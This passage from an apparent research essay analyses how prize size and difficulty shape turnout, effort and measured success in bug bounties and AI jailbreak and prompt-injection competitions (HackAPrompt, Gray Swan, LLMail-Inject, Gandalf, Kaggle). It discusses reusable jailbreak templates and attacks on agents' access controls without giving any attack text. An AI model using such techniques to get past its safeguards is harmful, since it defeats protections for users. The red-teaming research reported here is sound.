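Wang and colleagues explain their results with a similar division. Incidental researchers come across a bug while using a product and report it if the payment covers the trouble of writing it up. Paying them more doesn't make them find more bugs. Professional researchers choose what to work on, so a large reward can change their plans. (These two groups are much like the non-expert and expert hackers in the model of Gal-Or and colleagues.) Since most researchers are incidental, raising rewards barely changes how many people take part, even if the few professionals respond strongly.

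I find this explanation convincing, though nobody has tested it directly. A direct test would record how many hours the same people spent on each program before and after rewards increased.

### Rewards in 2026 and the flood of AI-written reports

The Google data come from before AI made it easy to write a plausible bug report. Since then, according to Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026) in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, Bugcrowd has reported that its queue grew by 334% in three weeks, the software project curl ended its bounty in January 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports, and GitHub began in May to require a working demonstration of every bug. Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, reported in July that GitHub had also divided its program into a public and a private one. By August, Apple had limited how many open reports a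 person could have, according to Ticong (2026) in *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*. Google has frozen its open-source bounty, one of the two programs that Wang and colleagues used for comparison, according to Garland (2026) in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*.

As with the machine translations on Taskcn, if a report takes almost no effort to produce, even a small chance of a reward makes it worth sending. A higher bounty may then bring in many more reports but not many more bugs, and a sponsor who counted submissions would greatly overestimate how much the extra money helped.

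The new rules can also drive away people whom sponsors want. Deposits and demands for working demonstrations take time or money from skilled researchers but don't affect criminals, who don't report what they find. In one calculation by Oyama and colleagues, tougher rules reduce the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. The company spends less on reviewing reports but suffers more attacks. If it leaves its bounty unchanged, it benefits overall only when reviewing is expensive enough.

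Some companies are raising rewards anyway. In November 2026 OpenAI raised its reward ranges for medium, high and critical security bugs, more than quadrupling their midpoints on average, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). The largest possible payout is now $172,000 with bonuses, but the $100,000 limit on base rewards for exceptional finds didn't change. This increase therefore benefits people who find ordinary bugs more than Google's increase did, and it may attract a different group.

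It will be hard to learn much from the results. OpenAI introduced bonuses for good reports and for loyal researchers at the same time. It also applied the new rates to reports still awaiting a decision and topped up bounties from the previous 30 days. Anyone who repeats Wang and colleagues' calculation will have to separate out these retroactive payments, because they rewarded work people did when they expected lower bounties.

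### What carries over to jailbreaks

The most useful lesson for a jailbreak competition is probably that a larger top prize should matter most to people with a realistic chance of winning it. There may be only a few such people, so turnout could stay flat even if the prize works. Google's reward rise would have looked like a failure if judged by the number of newcomers.

The warning about duplicates also applies to jailbreak competitions, at least those that pay only the first person to break a target. If a target is weak enough that several people break it independently, doubling the number of participants will mostly add duplicate breaks that earn nothing. The Bugcrowd result is less relevant to hard targets, because an extra participant rarely duplicates someone else's break.

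The elasticities are much harder to apply to jailbreaks, which aren't discrete the way software bugs are. A bug is usually either present or absent, and once the company has fixed it, the next person has to find a different one. When OpenAI launched its first bounty program in 2023, it excluded model safety problems because "they are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" (quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*). OpenAI has since opened a separate program for safety and abuse problems that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. That program requires a prompt injection to work at least half the time, which is one way to set a pass/fail threshold for something that varies by degree.

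A jailbreak can be partial, giving three answers out of five, or work on only one try in ten. The sponsor has to decide how complete or reliable a jailbreak must be to count as a finding, and that decision affects the measured elasticity, or how strongly findings respond to prize size. If a bigger prize persuades people to improve a jailbreak from three answers to four, the sponsor will see no response if the bounty requires five, but will see some if it pays on a sliding scale.

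Reuse causes the opposite problem, because one good technique might produce dozens of breaks in a competition that counts every combination of request and model separately. The number of breaks could then jump after a prize increase because one person found one such technique, much as a handful of Tier 0 bugs produced an elasticity above seven. Sponsors usually don't fix the target during a competition, so the technique keeps working. Extra effort will probably raise the number of breaks more than it raises the number of software bugs, but it may raise the number of distinct weaknesses less.

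Google's program also differed in offering a permanent range of targets, and much of the response came from people who moved from ordinary bugs to valuable ones. A company with one bounty for one universal jailbreak, like OpenAI's for biology, has no lower-paying targets for people to move from, so any extra effort has to come from their free time or from work for other sponsors. Google was also the only large company to raise its rewards in the second half of 2024, which made it more attractive than its rivals. If several AI companies raise their prizes together and compete for the same few experts, each should expect a smaller response.

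Google's researchers also had six months to hear about the new rewards, choose new targets and find bugs, whereas many jailbreak competitions last a few weeks. A professional with other commitments may not be able to rearrange them that quickly, however large the prize.

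## Prize pools and turnout across open jailbreak competitions

Sponsors of open jailbreak competitions have offered prize pools of $10,000 to $500,000, a wide enough range that any strong effect of money on turnout should be visible. In most of these contests, turnout was not proportional to the prize. The number of participants rose in exact proportion to the prize between two of Gray Swan's contests, but those contests differed in too many other ways to attribute the increase to the prize.

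HackAPrompt was one of the first large contests. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 2,800 people tried to make three language models print a set phrase or reveal a hidden key, across ten tasks. The other big event of 2023, backed by the White House, took place at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Learn Prompting, which ran HackAPrompt, says its own contest was twice as big but doesn't specify whether it means people or prompts. Turnout at the DEF CON event also depends on who is already at the convention. More than 30,000 people attended the convention when it hosted a later round, according to a participant's account from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

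OpenAI opened the contest with the largest pool on 5 August 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI launches red teaming*. The contest offered $500,000 for flaws in gpt-oss-20b, a model anyone can download, and ran on Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller contest that tested published defences against prompt injection. The table also includes the attack track of a Singapore government contest, from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Global Challenge for Safe and Secure Large Language Models (LLMs) Track 1*.

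| Competition | Date | Prize pool | Length | Targets | Participants | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt | 2023 | $37,500, partly in credits | | 3 models, 10 tasks | over 2,800 | about 600,000 | about 78,000 |
| Singapore's Global Challenge | Jul–Sep 2024 | | 11 weeks | | over 300 | | |
| Gray Swan championship | Sep 2024 | $40,000 | | 25 models | | | |
| LLMail-Inject | from Dec 2024 | $10,000 | | 40 levels | 621 registered | | |
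| Gray Swan agent challenge | Mar–Apr 2025 | $171,800 | 30 days | 22 models, 44 scenarios | almost 2,000 | 1.8 million | over 62,000 |
| HackAPrompt 2.0 | 2025 | over $100,000 | | | | | |
| OpenAI's Kaggle contest | from Aug 2025 | $500,000 | | 1 model | over 5,900 joined | | |
| Contest of Nasr and colleagues | 2025 | $20,000 | | 10 models, 40 challenges | over 500 | | |
| Gray Swan indirect injection | late 2025 | $40,000 | 3 weeks | 13 models, 41 scenarios | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 |
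| Gray Swan Arena relaunch | from Oct 2026 | $300,000 | 3 weeks | | | | |

### Two contests at $86 per participant

The agent challenge offered $171,800 and drew almost 2,000 people, which is $86 for each of them. The indirect prompt injection contest offered $40,000 and drew 464 people, which is also $86 each. The larger contest had 4.3 times the prize and 4.3 times the turnout, so the reward elasticity of entry comes out at one:

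$$\frac{\ln(2000/464)}{\ln(171{,}800/40{,}000)}\approx 1.0$$

The Tullock model with constant returns predicts that the elasticity of turnout with respect to the prize is one half. Given 464 people in the smaller contest, it predicts about 960 in the larger one. The version with diminishing returns predicts an elasticity of one, which matches the observed turnout, but it also predicts that each person does the same amount of work at both prizes. However, people made about 900 attempts each in the larger contest and 585 in the smaller.

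The longer schedule could explain that difference, since 900 attempts per person over 30 days is 30 a day and 585 over three weeks is 28 a day. But Dziemian and colleagues left the first wave out of their results, and the two main waves took only about two weeks. Over two weeks, 585 attempts is about 42 a day, so participants in the contest with the larger prize made fewer attempts per day.

The bug-bounty estimates for bugs of all kinds at Google and HackerOne were between 0.1 and 0.3, far lower than the elasticity of about 1.35 for successful attacks between the two Gray Swan contests. Successful attacks are the fair comparison because the bug-bounty estimates measure findings. Prize size may have a larger effect in jailbreak competitions, since anyone can type an attack into a web page, but the estimate from two contests is also much less reliable than the others.

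### Why two contests can't establish an elasticity

Any two contests with different prizes will produce an elasticity, whatever caused the difference in turnout. Let *R* be the ratio of the prizes, and let *D* be the factor by which everything else about the larger contest raised its turnout. Then

$$\text{measured elasticity}=\text{true elasticity}+\frac{\ln D}{\ln R}$$

With *R* at 4.3, the true elasticity is about 0.5 if the other differences doubled turnout, about 0.25 if they tripled it, and about 1.5 if they halved it.

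A doubling is easy to believe. The agent challenge ran for longer and had nine more models. It also accepted ordinary chat attacks, while the later contest required indirect injections. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacks on agents now take much more technical expertise than fooling a chatbot did. (Length alone doesn't bring a crowd. Singapore's contest was open for 11 weeks and drew about 300 people, many of them from universities and research institutes.)

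Gray Swan also promoted the agent challenge in ways that could raise turnout directly. An early notice, *Gray Swan AI's Biggest AI Jailbreaking Arena Yet!* (2025), offered five Apple laptops and gave people who invited friends a better chance of getting one. The top ten entrants won fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the UK institute.

Gray Swan could advertise the later contest to more people who already knew its platform, as it counted more than 6,600 community members by about October 2025. However, those people had also had more chances to lose interest, and other sponsors had been competing for their time.

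The contest with the larger prize also came first, so a fall in interest during 2025 would look the same as an effect of prize size.

The prize pool also depended on the number of targets. Each model included in all four waves added $1,200 to the pool through the $300 first-break awards. It also gave entrants another target to attack.

The size of the prize is also uncertain. The early notice advertised "$130K+", and Gray Swan credits co-sponsors with raising the total to $171,800. If people decided to enter based on the first figure, the elasticity is 1.24.

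### The other contests

HackAPrompt had more than six times as many participants in 2023 as the roughly 440 it would have had at one person per $86 of prize money. The same rate would have given Microsoft's LLMail-Inject about 120 participants, but Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) reports 621 registrations in 224 teams.

| Competition | Pool | Pool per participant | First prize |
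|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt 2023 | $37,500 | $13 | $5,000 plus $7,000 in credits |
| LLMail-Inject | $10,000 | $16 | $4,000 |
| Contest of Nasr and colleagues | $20,000 | $40 | $8,000 |
| Kaggle, everyone who joined | $500,000 | $85 | $50,000 |
| Gray Swan agent challenge | $171,800 | $86 | $2,000 |
| Gray Swan indirect injection | $40,000 | $86 | |
| Kaggle, entries submitted | $500,000 | $833 | $50,000 |

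MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), a notice from a machine learning centre in Munich, reports that more than 5,900 people joined the Kaggle contest but just over 600 entries were ranked. Durner, in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, also counts more than 600 submissions, which he says came in "despite slim odds of winning". The number of people who made at least one attempt lies somewhere between the two figures, because some entries came from teams and some people surely tried the model on their own computers, found nothing worth reporting and never submitted anything. The prize pool works out to $85 for each person who joined, which would make this contest a third match, but to more than that for each person who made an attempt.

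Other pairs of contests give different elasticities. Gray Swan's indirect injection contest had twice the prize of the one run by Nasr and colleagues but slightly fewer participants, which gives an elasticity of about −0.1. Comparing HackAPrompt in 2023 with the agent challenge gives −0.2. Comparing LLMail-Inject with everyone who joined on Kaggle gives 0.6, so someone who wanted to confirm the Tullock prediction of one half could choose that pair.

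The contests with little cash fit the theory worst. HackAPrompt's cash prizes totaled only $16,500, about $6 per participant, and the rest of its pool was mostly credits for sponsors' products. But language models were new to most people in 2023, and entrants only had to make a model output a harmless phrase. They solved nine of the ten tasks within days. Learn Prompting could also advertise to more than 20,000 people in its own chat channel. A contest with advantages like these probably doesn't need much money to attract many entrants.

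A contest on the same platform with no cash prizes would make a better comparison. Gray Swan has one, a weekly series of practice challenges. Gray Swan's *Proving Ground* promotes the series as training for the prize competitions and as a way to build a record that leads to paid work. Comparing its turnout with that of the paid contests in the same months would help show how many people come for the money.

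### What a typical entrant could expect to win

The first prizes in the table are in a very different order from the pools. The agent challenge had the second-largest pool and the smallest first prize, because Gray Swan spread the money over many awards. A person deciding whether to enter should care about neither figure. What matters is each award multiplied by that person's own chance of winning it:

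$$\text{expected winnings}=\sum_k P_k V_k$$

where *V*ₖ is the size of award *k* and *P*ₖ the chance of getting it.

In the agent challenge, Gray Swan paid 161 of the almost 2,000 participants an average of $1,067 each, and the top ten took $53,700, or 31% of the money. The average across all participants was $86, but more than nine in ten received nothing.

One reason was the minimum payout in the Gray Swan rules. Entrants had to earn at least $100 across all awards to get paid, and smaller sums carried over to future competitions. The three $15,000 shared pools covered only the first 15,000 breaks. If that cap applied to each pool separately, a break was worth at least $1. Someone who found 60 breaks at that rate and won nothing else would have left with a $60 credit.

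The easiest award for a beginner to win was one of the 50 newcomer awards of $100. If Gray Swan had added $40,000 to the prizes for the top ten places, the advertised pool would have grown by 23%, but a beginner's expected winnings would barely have increased. The same money would have paid for 400 more newcomer awards. Turnout would probably have differed between these two options, even though the advertised pool would have been the same.

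Other sponsors concentrated the money much more. Nasr and colleagues reserved $14,600 of their $20,000 for the seven highest scorers. They also paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge, but a rival could take that award with a shorter attack, so nobody could be sure of the money until the end. On Kaggle, Holistic AI, one of ten winning teams, received $50,000. An entry there had only about one chance in 60 of earning anything, so it was worth $833 on average. In the agent challenge the chance was about one in 12.

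HackAPrompt 2.0 combined several of these awards. Yanni's *HackAPrompt 2.0 x OpenAI* describes $30,000 shared among successful jailbreaks, $40,000 in $500 awards for the shortest ones, and $30,000 for the funniest or strangest. An expert could aim for the $500 awards, while someone with a sense of humour might have a decent chance at the prizes for funny or strange jailbreaks.

A sponsor may also advertise prize money that nobody wins. By about October 2025, Gray Swan had awarded $38,000 of the $42,000 prize pool in one of its early contests, which was still open. If a sponsor sets hard conditions, entrants may expect to share far less than the advertised pool.

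A pool total also doesn't show the steps between awards, which can strongly affect effort. At the later DEF CON event, organisers paid more for flaws that entrants backed with enough examples. The CSET participant had eight working prompts when a judge explained that a higher bounty required twenty. He wrote twelve more, partly for the money and partly because of the encouragement, and won the grand prize for the best single submission. Without that threshold, he might well have stopped at eight, whatever the size of the total pool.

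### When the prize changed within a contest

Comparisons within one contest avoid some of these problems, because the publicity and the crowd are the same. HackAPrompt 2023 had a separate $2,000 prize for the best submission that used only FlanT5-XXL, one of its three models. Schulhoff and colleagues had expected GPT-3 to get the most use, because it was famous, had fewer defences than ChatGPT and was the testing tool's default. But entrants tried about 228,000 prompts on FlanT5-XXL and about 56,000 on GPT-3. They tried about 277,000 on ChatGPT, which earned double points.

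Schulhoff and colleagues attribute this to the Flan prize and the ChatGPT bonus. Some entrants also told them that Flan was easier to fool on the early tasks, although overall success rates were similar, at 8% for Flan and 7% for GPT-3. This doesn't rule the explanation out, because people may have tried Flan on harder tasks. Still, the result matches what happened at Google, where veterans moved towards the bugs whose rewards had risen most. Neither shift shows that the extra money brought in anyone new.

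HackAPrompt 2.0 came closer to a useful test by raising a prize pool partway through, but it made other changes at the same time. Its track on chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons started with a $50,000 pool. Learn Prompting's *4 New CBRNE Challenges + a $65,000 Prize Pool* then announced a 30% increase, four new "very difficult" challenges, and a later deadline. Even a complete daily record of entrants couldn't separate the effects of these three changes. If Learn Prompting had raised the pool a week before changing anything else, that week's new entrants would have given a rough estimate of the effect of the larger pool.

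### What the 2026 relaunch could show

Gray Swan's October 2026 contest, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, has a $300,000 prize pool, the largest in the company's history. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored it. Kahn's report from the opening day does not include turnout figures, but the earlier contests allow some predictions.

| Elasticity of entry | Starting from the $40,000 contest | Starting from the $171,800 contest |
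|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,480 people | 3,490 people |
| 0.5 | 1,270 | 2,640 |
| 0.2 | 690 | 2,240 |
| 0 | 464 | 2,000 |

The choice of baseline contest matters more than the choice between most of the elasticities. If 2,000 people took part, the elasticity would be 0.7 measured from the first contest and zero measured from the second. The $40,000 contest is the better baseline because it also used only indirect injections, but it took place about a year earlier, against weaker models.

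In the relaunch, Gray Swan changed the prize, redesigned the Arena, and added beginners' challenges, training certificates and a route into paid testing. Fredrikson said that the Arena community would be shrinking if the company hadn't worked to keep it engaged. A high turnout could be due to any of these changes or to that work.

The best baseline would be a recent round of the same contest. Gray Swan held one in each of June, July and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. If the company published the prize and turnout for each round, readers could at least compare the jump to $300,000 with a series of similar events. Contests with equal prizes would also help. Dziemian's *Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship 2024* announced $40,000 in bounties for that championship, the same sum as in the indirect injection contest. The difference in turnout between those two would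 show how much turnout varies for reasons other than the total prize.

### How a sponsor could measure the effect

Sponsors could most easily improve the evidence by publishing, for each contest, the prizes advertised on each date, the number of people who registered, the number who made at least one attempt, and the number of attempts per day. Anonymous identifiers kept consistent across contests would show whether a larger prize brought in new people or made the same people work longer. But sponsors would still choose when to offer more money, and they might do so just when targets got harder.

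Randomising the prize solves that problem, and a sponsor could do it in at least three ways.

The easiest test is to vary the prize between targets in one contest. Gray Swan could randomly assign $1,000 prizes to some of its anonymous models and $3,000 prizes to others. This would measure how strongly people move towards better-paid targets but, as on Taskcn, it would overstate the effect of raising every prize.

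To measure how prize size affects turnout, a sponsor could randomise the prize between rounds of a regular contest, announcing every round in the same way and keeping the format and difficulty as similar as possible. If turnout normally varies by about 40% from round to round, and half the rounds have triple the prize, eight rounds would give the elasticity of turnout with respect to the prize only to within about 0.5 either way. Getting within 0.25 would take about 32 rounds. Even at one a month, that is nearly three years, and the models and the pool of entrants would both change in that time.

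Personal offers would be faster. A sponsor could pick 3,000 people from its mailing list and promise half of them $100 for their first successful break and the other half $300. If 3% of the $100 group took part, it would have 45 entrants. The $300 group would then have 78 if the elasticity were one half, and 135 if it were one. The estimated elasticity would be accurate to within about 0.3, and the bonuses would cost at most $45,000, even if every entrant succeeded.

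Such a trial would probably overstate the response to a larger pool, for two reasons. People in the same chat channel would compare offers, and those with the smaller one might stay away out of annoyance. A personal bonus also doesn't depend on how many others enter, whereas a larger public prize attracts rivals who reduce everyone's chance of winning it. A sponsor could correct for some of this by also running a few randomised rounds and comparing them with the personal offers, to estimate how much the extra competition reduces people's response to money.

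## How difficulty affects effort and success within a competition

Within a single competition, the date, platform and participants are the same for every target, so differences in effort are easier to link to difficulty. The best example is the indirect prompt injection competition of late 2025, where about as many people attacked the hard models as the easy ones. But Gray Swan had hidden the models' identities, so the even turnout may show only that entrants couldn't tell in advance which models were hard.

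### Thirteen models with hidden names

Each entrant chose a scenario and a model from a list. Gray Swan sorted each entrant's list alphabetically by the models' random names, and the website preselected the first model, so the default was effectively random. If everyone had started with the default, about 36 of the 464 entrants would have started on each model.

| | Attempts | Success rate per attempt | Successes | Scenarios broken at least once |
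|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19,600 | 8.5% | about 1,670 | 37 of 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12,000 | 0.5% | about 60 | 13 of 37 |
| Average of all 13 models | 20,900 | 3.2% | 665 | |

The test differed between models. Three of them can't process images, so they skipped the eight scenarios in which an agent operates a computer screen. Attacks on Gemini succeeded most often in those scenarios, at a rate of 16.2%, and Dziemian and colleagues note that without them the gap between Gemini and the other models would shrink substantially. GPT-5.1 was included only in the second of the two main waves.

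### Whether entrants avoided the hard models

Most models drew between 130 and 160 attackers. This similar turnout only weakly supports the prediction that a harder target leaves entry unchanged. Nobody could avoid a hard model before trying it, so turnout would have been fairly even however much people disliked difficulty. The average entrant tried only about four of the 13 models.

Attempt counts are better evidence of how difficulty affects effort, because people could leave a model after it had resisted them for a while. Opus was 17 times harder to break than Gemini and received 39% fewer attempts. If difficulty explains the whole difference, a 10% lower success rate goes with about 2% fewer attempts. This weak relationship doesn't extend to the other models, since Gemini was the easiest to break but received slightly fewer attempts than average.

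This is puzzling if every break counts the same, because an attempt on Gemini was 17 times as likely to succeed as one on Opus. Perhaps entrants didn't know which models were easier. At the average success rates, someone who makes 30 attempts on a model has a 93% chance of at least one break if it's Gemini and 14% if it's Opus, so a persistent entrant would soon notice the difference. But the busiest 50 people made about 88% of the attempts, which leaves about 80 each for everyone else, spread over several models and scenarios. Most entrants probably never learned which of their models were hard, though the busiest surely did.

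The scoring may explain why the busiest entrants didn't all focus on Gemini. In two other Gray Swan competitions, *Agent Red Teaming* and *Dangerous Reasoning*, eliciting the same behaviour from the same model a second time earned no extra points. If the indirect injection competition had the same rule, entrants who had broken Gemini in every scenario would have had to break another model to score again.

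Such a rule also changes how many attempts to expect on each model. If people work on each scenario until they break it or have failed 20 times, they will make about 10 attempts per scenario on a model with Gemini's success rate and 19 on one with Opus's, because they can rarely stop early on Opus. Opus would then receive nearly twice as many attempts as Gemini, but it received far fewer, so people must have given up on it sooner or skipped more of its scenarios. Measured against this rule, difficulty discouraged effort more than the raw counts suggest.

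These findings are consistent with contest theory, whose prediction that effort stays the same applies to a contest that becomes harder for everyone and offers no easier alternative. When people can see differences between targets and choose among them, they spread their effort much less evenly. In HackAPrompt, which named its three models and rewarded attacks on them differently, the most popular model received five times as many attempts as the least popular. On Taskcn, where translators could read a text before deciding whether to translate it, fewer people chose the harder texts.

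Microsoft's email competition also told entrants which defences they faced. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025) reports that the competition ran for eight weeks with 40 levels, then reopened for five weeks with 24 levels and stronger defences. The success rate fell from 0.8% to 0.3% of submissions, and submissions per level per day fell by about a third, from 166 to 108. Difficulty may have discouraged entrants, but the second phase was also less novel, and Microsoft had blocked the attacks that people already knew.

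### Why successes kept pace with attempts

In the indirect injection competition, each model's breaks rose roughly in a straight line with attempts, and Dziemian reports "no sign of a plateau". If the easy weaknesses in a model had run out, each further thousand attempts would have produced fewer breaks than the last.

This suggests that the crowd as a whole did not face diminishing returns per attempt, but it is weaker evidence about individuals. Someone running out of ideas may think longer before each attempt, which would keep the line straight while the hours per break rise. The mix of people may also change if casual entrants leave early and skilled ones stay. The second main wave added new scenarios, which gave entrants more targets when the old ones might have been running out.

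A sponsor who wants to find different weaknesses will see diminishing returns even if the line is straight. Entrants broke Gemini in all 37 scenarios, an average of about 45 times per scenario. After the first break in a scenario, more breaks could reveal new methods but not new vulnerable scenarios.

The lines also bent in places. Gemini, Qwen3 VL and SecAlign began to break faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, and the lines for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 turned sharply upward. Dziemian and colleagues link the upturns for Kimi and DeepSeek to the discovery of reusable templates. The most successful template worked with little change in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

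A simple example shows how a template bends the line. Suppose that 2% of attempts succeed until somebody finds a method that works 20% of the time. If a fifth of later attempts use it, the overall success rate rises to 5.6%. The model is no weaker than before and nobody is working harder. (A flat stretch can mislead in the same way: SecAlign's line levelled off for a while because the model was temporarily unavailable.)

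When a jailbreak method is reusable, each further break can take less work, which favours a single prize in Moldovanu and Sela's model. For example, the first break with a new method may take days and the next twenty an afternoon. The argument for a single prize weakens once the method has worked everywhere it can, because the next break then requires a new idea.

### Who quit and who tried and failed

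In a capture-the-flag competition, security specialists prove they have solved each task by finding a hidden piece of text. The bug-bounty company HackerOne and the training company Hack The Box held one on AI systems in September 2025, with 11 tasks over ten days. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025) report in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* that 98% of active players solved the first task and 34% solved the last.

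The 98% is high almost by definition, because players counted as "active" only if they had solved at least one task. Another 287 people registered but solved nothing, and the published figures don't separate those who tried from those who never started. Of all 504 people who registered, 42% solved the first task and 15% solved the last.

The last task required several steps to get past an AI system's access controls. Of the 143 active players who didn't solve it, 96 started it and failed, and 47 never started it. Readers can also use the published counts to separate out the players who had solved all ten other tasks.

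| Active players | Number | Started the last task | Solved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved all ten other tasks | 123 | 123 | 72 |
| Everyone else | 94 | 47 | 2 |
| Total | 217 | 170 | 74 |

All of the strongest players started the last task, though about 40% of them found it too hard to solve. Half of the other players never started it, and they were probably right not to, since only two of the 47 who did start succeeded. This fits the earlier argument that people put in effort only if they think it might work. However, starting a task takes very little effort, and the figures don't show how long anyone kept at it. Some players may also have run out of time.

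The success rate on the last task therefore depends on which participants are counted. Solvers made up 15% of registrants, 34% of active players, 44% of those who started the task, and 59% of those who had solved all the others.

About a third of active players solved all 11 tasks, and the median active player solved ten. *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF*, the organisers' summary by Bozdemir and Bertollo, nevertheless contrasts those who solved everything with many who "solved very little". The summary also says that manipulating a model's output is easier than extracting secrets from it, with average success rates of 82.5% on the only two manipulation tasks and 74.6% on the nine extraction tasks. Most of that gap comes from the very hard last task, which was an extraction task. Without it, the extraction average rises to about 80%.

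### When chance decides the difficulty

People in both events could choose their targets. The online game Gandalf comes closer to an experiment. Players try to talk a language model into revealing a password, and each level has a different defence. For *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025), the security company Lakera randomly assigned each player one of three OpenAI models and one of three versions of the game, and shuffled the order of the three middle levels. The trial ran for five weeks in late 2024 and collected about 280,000 attacks from some 15,000 players.

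The table shows the middle levels for GPT-3.5 in the version where the model acts as a general chatbot.

| Defence | Players who never got the password | Average attacks by those who did |
|---|---|---|
| A second AI check on each answer | 15% | 4.4 |
| A filter for certain words | 52% | 21.1 |
| Long, detailed instructions to the model | 82% | 28.2 |

Successful players made more than six times as many attacks against the hardest of these defences as against the easiest, and far more people left the hardest one without succeeding. Harder defences therefore took more effort to beat, and fewer people beat them. It is unclear whether difficulty raised or lowered total effort, because the last column leaves out everyone who failed.

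The game had no time limit, so players failed only by quitting. The average number of attacks successful players needed is therefore a poor measure of difficulty when nearly everyone gives up. In one version, 83% of GPT-4o-mini players failed against the combined defences, yet those who succeeded needed only two attacks on average. There were probably very few of them, and they may have started with a method that already worked.

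Lakera avoided a much stronger model partly because it feared players would get discouraged, though it didn't test this in depth. Players weren't competing for a cash prize, so people in a paid competition might persist longer.

### Why a success rate is a poor measure of difficulty

Entrants often develop an attack on one target and then reuse it on the next. Most of the failed attempts are then recorded against the first target, which makes it look harder than the second. Abdelnabi and colleagues found signs of this in Microsoft's competition. Against a defence called Prompt Shield, successful teams needed an average of 157 submissions at the first of four retrieval levels, which the organisers had designed to be the easiest, but only about 50 at each of the other three.

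They therefore compared levels by team success rate, the number of teams that solved a level divided by the number that attempted it. Failed submissions and the order in which a team tackles the levels don't affect this rate. On the fourth retrieval level with GPT-4o-mini, 60% of teams got past Prompt Shield, 32% got past an AI judge, and 17% got past all the defences at once. Across all retrieval levels, teams also averaged fewer submissions before their first success against Prompt Shield (89) than against the judge (506). But the number of submissions varies enormously between teams, and the averages leave out teams that never succeeded.

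Team success rates can also mislead, because they don't count a team that looks at a hard level and skips it as a failure. A hard level that attracts mainly good teams will therefore look easier than it is. Suppose that two targets are equally hard, and that skilled entrants succeed on 10% of attempts and novices on 1%. If skilled entrants make 80% of the attempts on one target and 20% on the other, the success rates will be 8.2% and 2.8%. Microsoft's scoring encouraged such sorting by giving more points for levels that fewer teams had solved.

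The same problem could affect comparisons between types of attack. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that in Gray Swan's spring 2025 competition, indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%. Agents may well be worse at resisting indirect attacks, but better entrants may also have spent more of their time on indirect attacks.

Repeated attempts cause a different problem, because even a small chance of success adds up. At Opus's rate of 0.5%, someone needs only 139 independent attempts for an even chance of a break. The success rate per person can therefore be much higher than the success rate per attempt. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show how large this effect can be in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They sent an older model, Llama 2, a set of supposedly harmful requests 50 times each, without using a jailbreak. For 83%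 of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% with about 50 tries, although with a different judge.

Payment rules also affect the success rate. If failed attempts aren't penalised, entrants have a reason to send many of them. Microsoft didn't penalise failures, and entrants made 370,724 submissions in the main phase, of which 3,018 succeeded. One winning team used a language model to generate variants of its attack. Where a sponsor pays by the number of breaks, entrants also have a reason to reuse a working method wherever it still earns money, which raises the success rate against targets that are already weak.

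Judging errors can also make equally robust models appear different. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models on which attacks actually succeed half the time. The judge is 80% accurate on both but makes different kinds of mistakes, so attacks appear to succeed 60% of the time on one model and 46% on the other. Small errors matter most for robust models. If a judge wrongly counted 0.5% of failed attacks as successes, a model that nobody could break would have the same attack success rate as Opus. Judging errors are less of a concern in the indirect injection competition, because in 39 of its 41 scenarios a program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action.

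To remove the effect of entrants' choices, Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 attacks that had succeeded during the competition and ran them against every model. The attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% against Opus, an 18-fold gap close to the one in the competition. But Gemini was no longer the weakest model, since the attacks succeeded 53% of the time against Qwen3 VL and 51% against Nova 1 Premier. The competition's results were apparently right about which model was strongest but exaggerated how far Gemini was behind the rest.

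The rerun is also biased, because most of its attacks had originally broken weaker models and only 44 had broken Opus. Still, it allows comparisons with models that weren't in the competition. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, broke 16% of the time, much less often than its predecessor.

CAISI suggests that such competitions can help people compare the risks of different models. That seems reasonable when the gap between models is large and appears again in a rerun. Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating absolute success rates as measures of security in real use, partly because entrants spread their effort unevenly.

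A fixed set of attacks measures a target's difficulty better, but it can't show how people respond to that difficulty. To study their response, a sponsor could randomly assign each entrant a model, prevent them from switching, and record how many attempts they make before they stop. If the sponsor also told half of the entrants how often earlier attackers had succeeded, it could separate the effect of difficulty itself from the effect of knowing about it.

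## Bounties for universal jailbreaks at Anthropic and OpenAI

Universal jailbreaks are the hardest task that sponsors pay for in these competitions, so their prizes are the most likely to go unclaimed. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic raised its top reward for one from $15,000 to $35,000, and OpenAI raised its own from $25,000 to $50,000. It is unclear from the published record what the larger rewards achieved, because Anthropic changed its defences and rules along with the reward, and OpenAI does not appear to have published how many people took part or whether anyone won.

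### Anthropic's first program

In the summer of 2024, Anthropic invited people to apply to attack filters it had not yet released. *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* explains that the company limited entry partly so it could give timely feedback on each submission.

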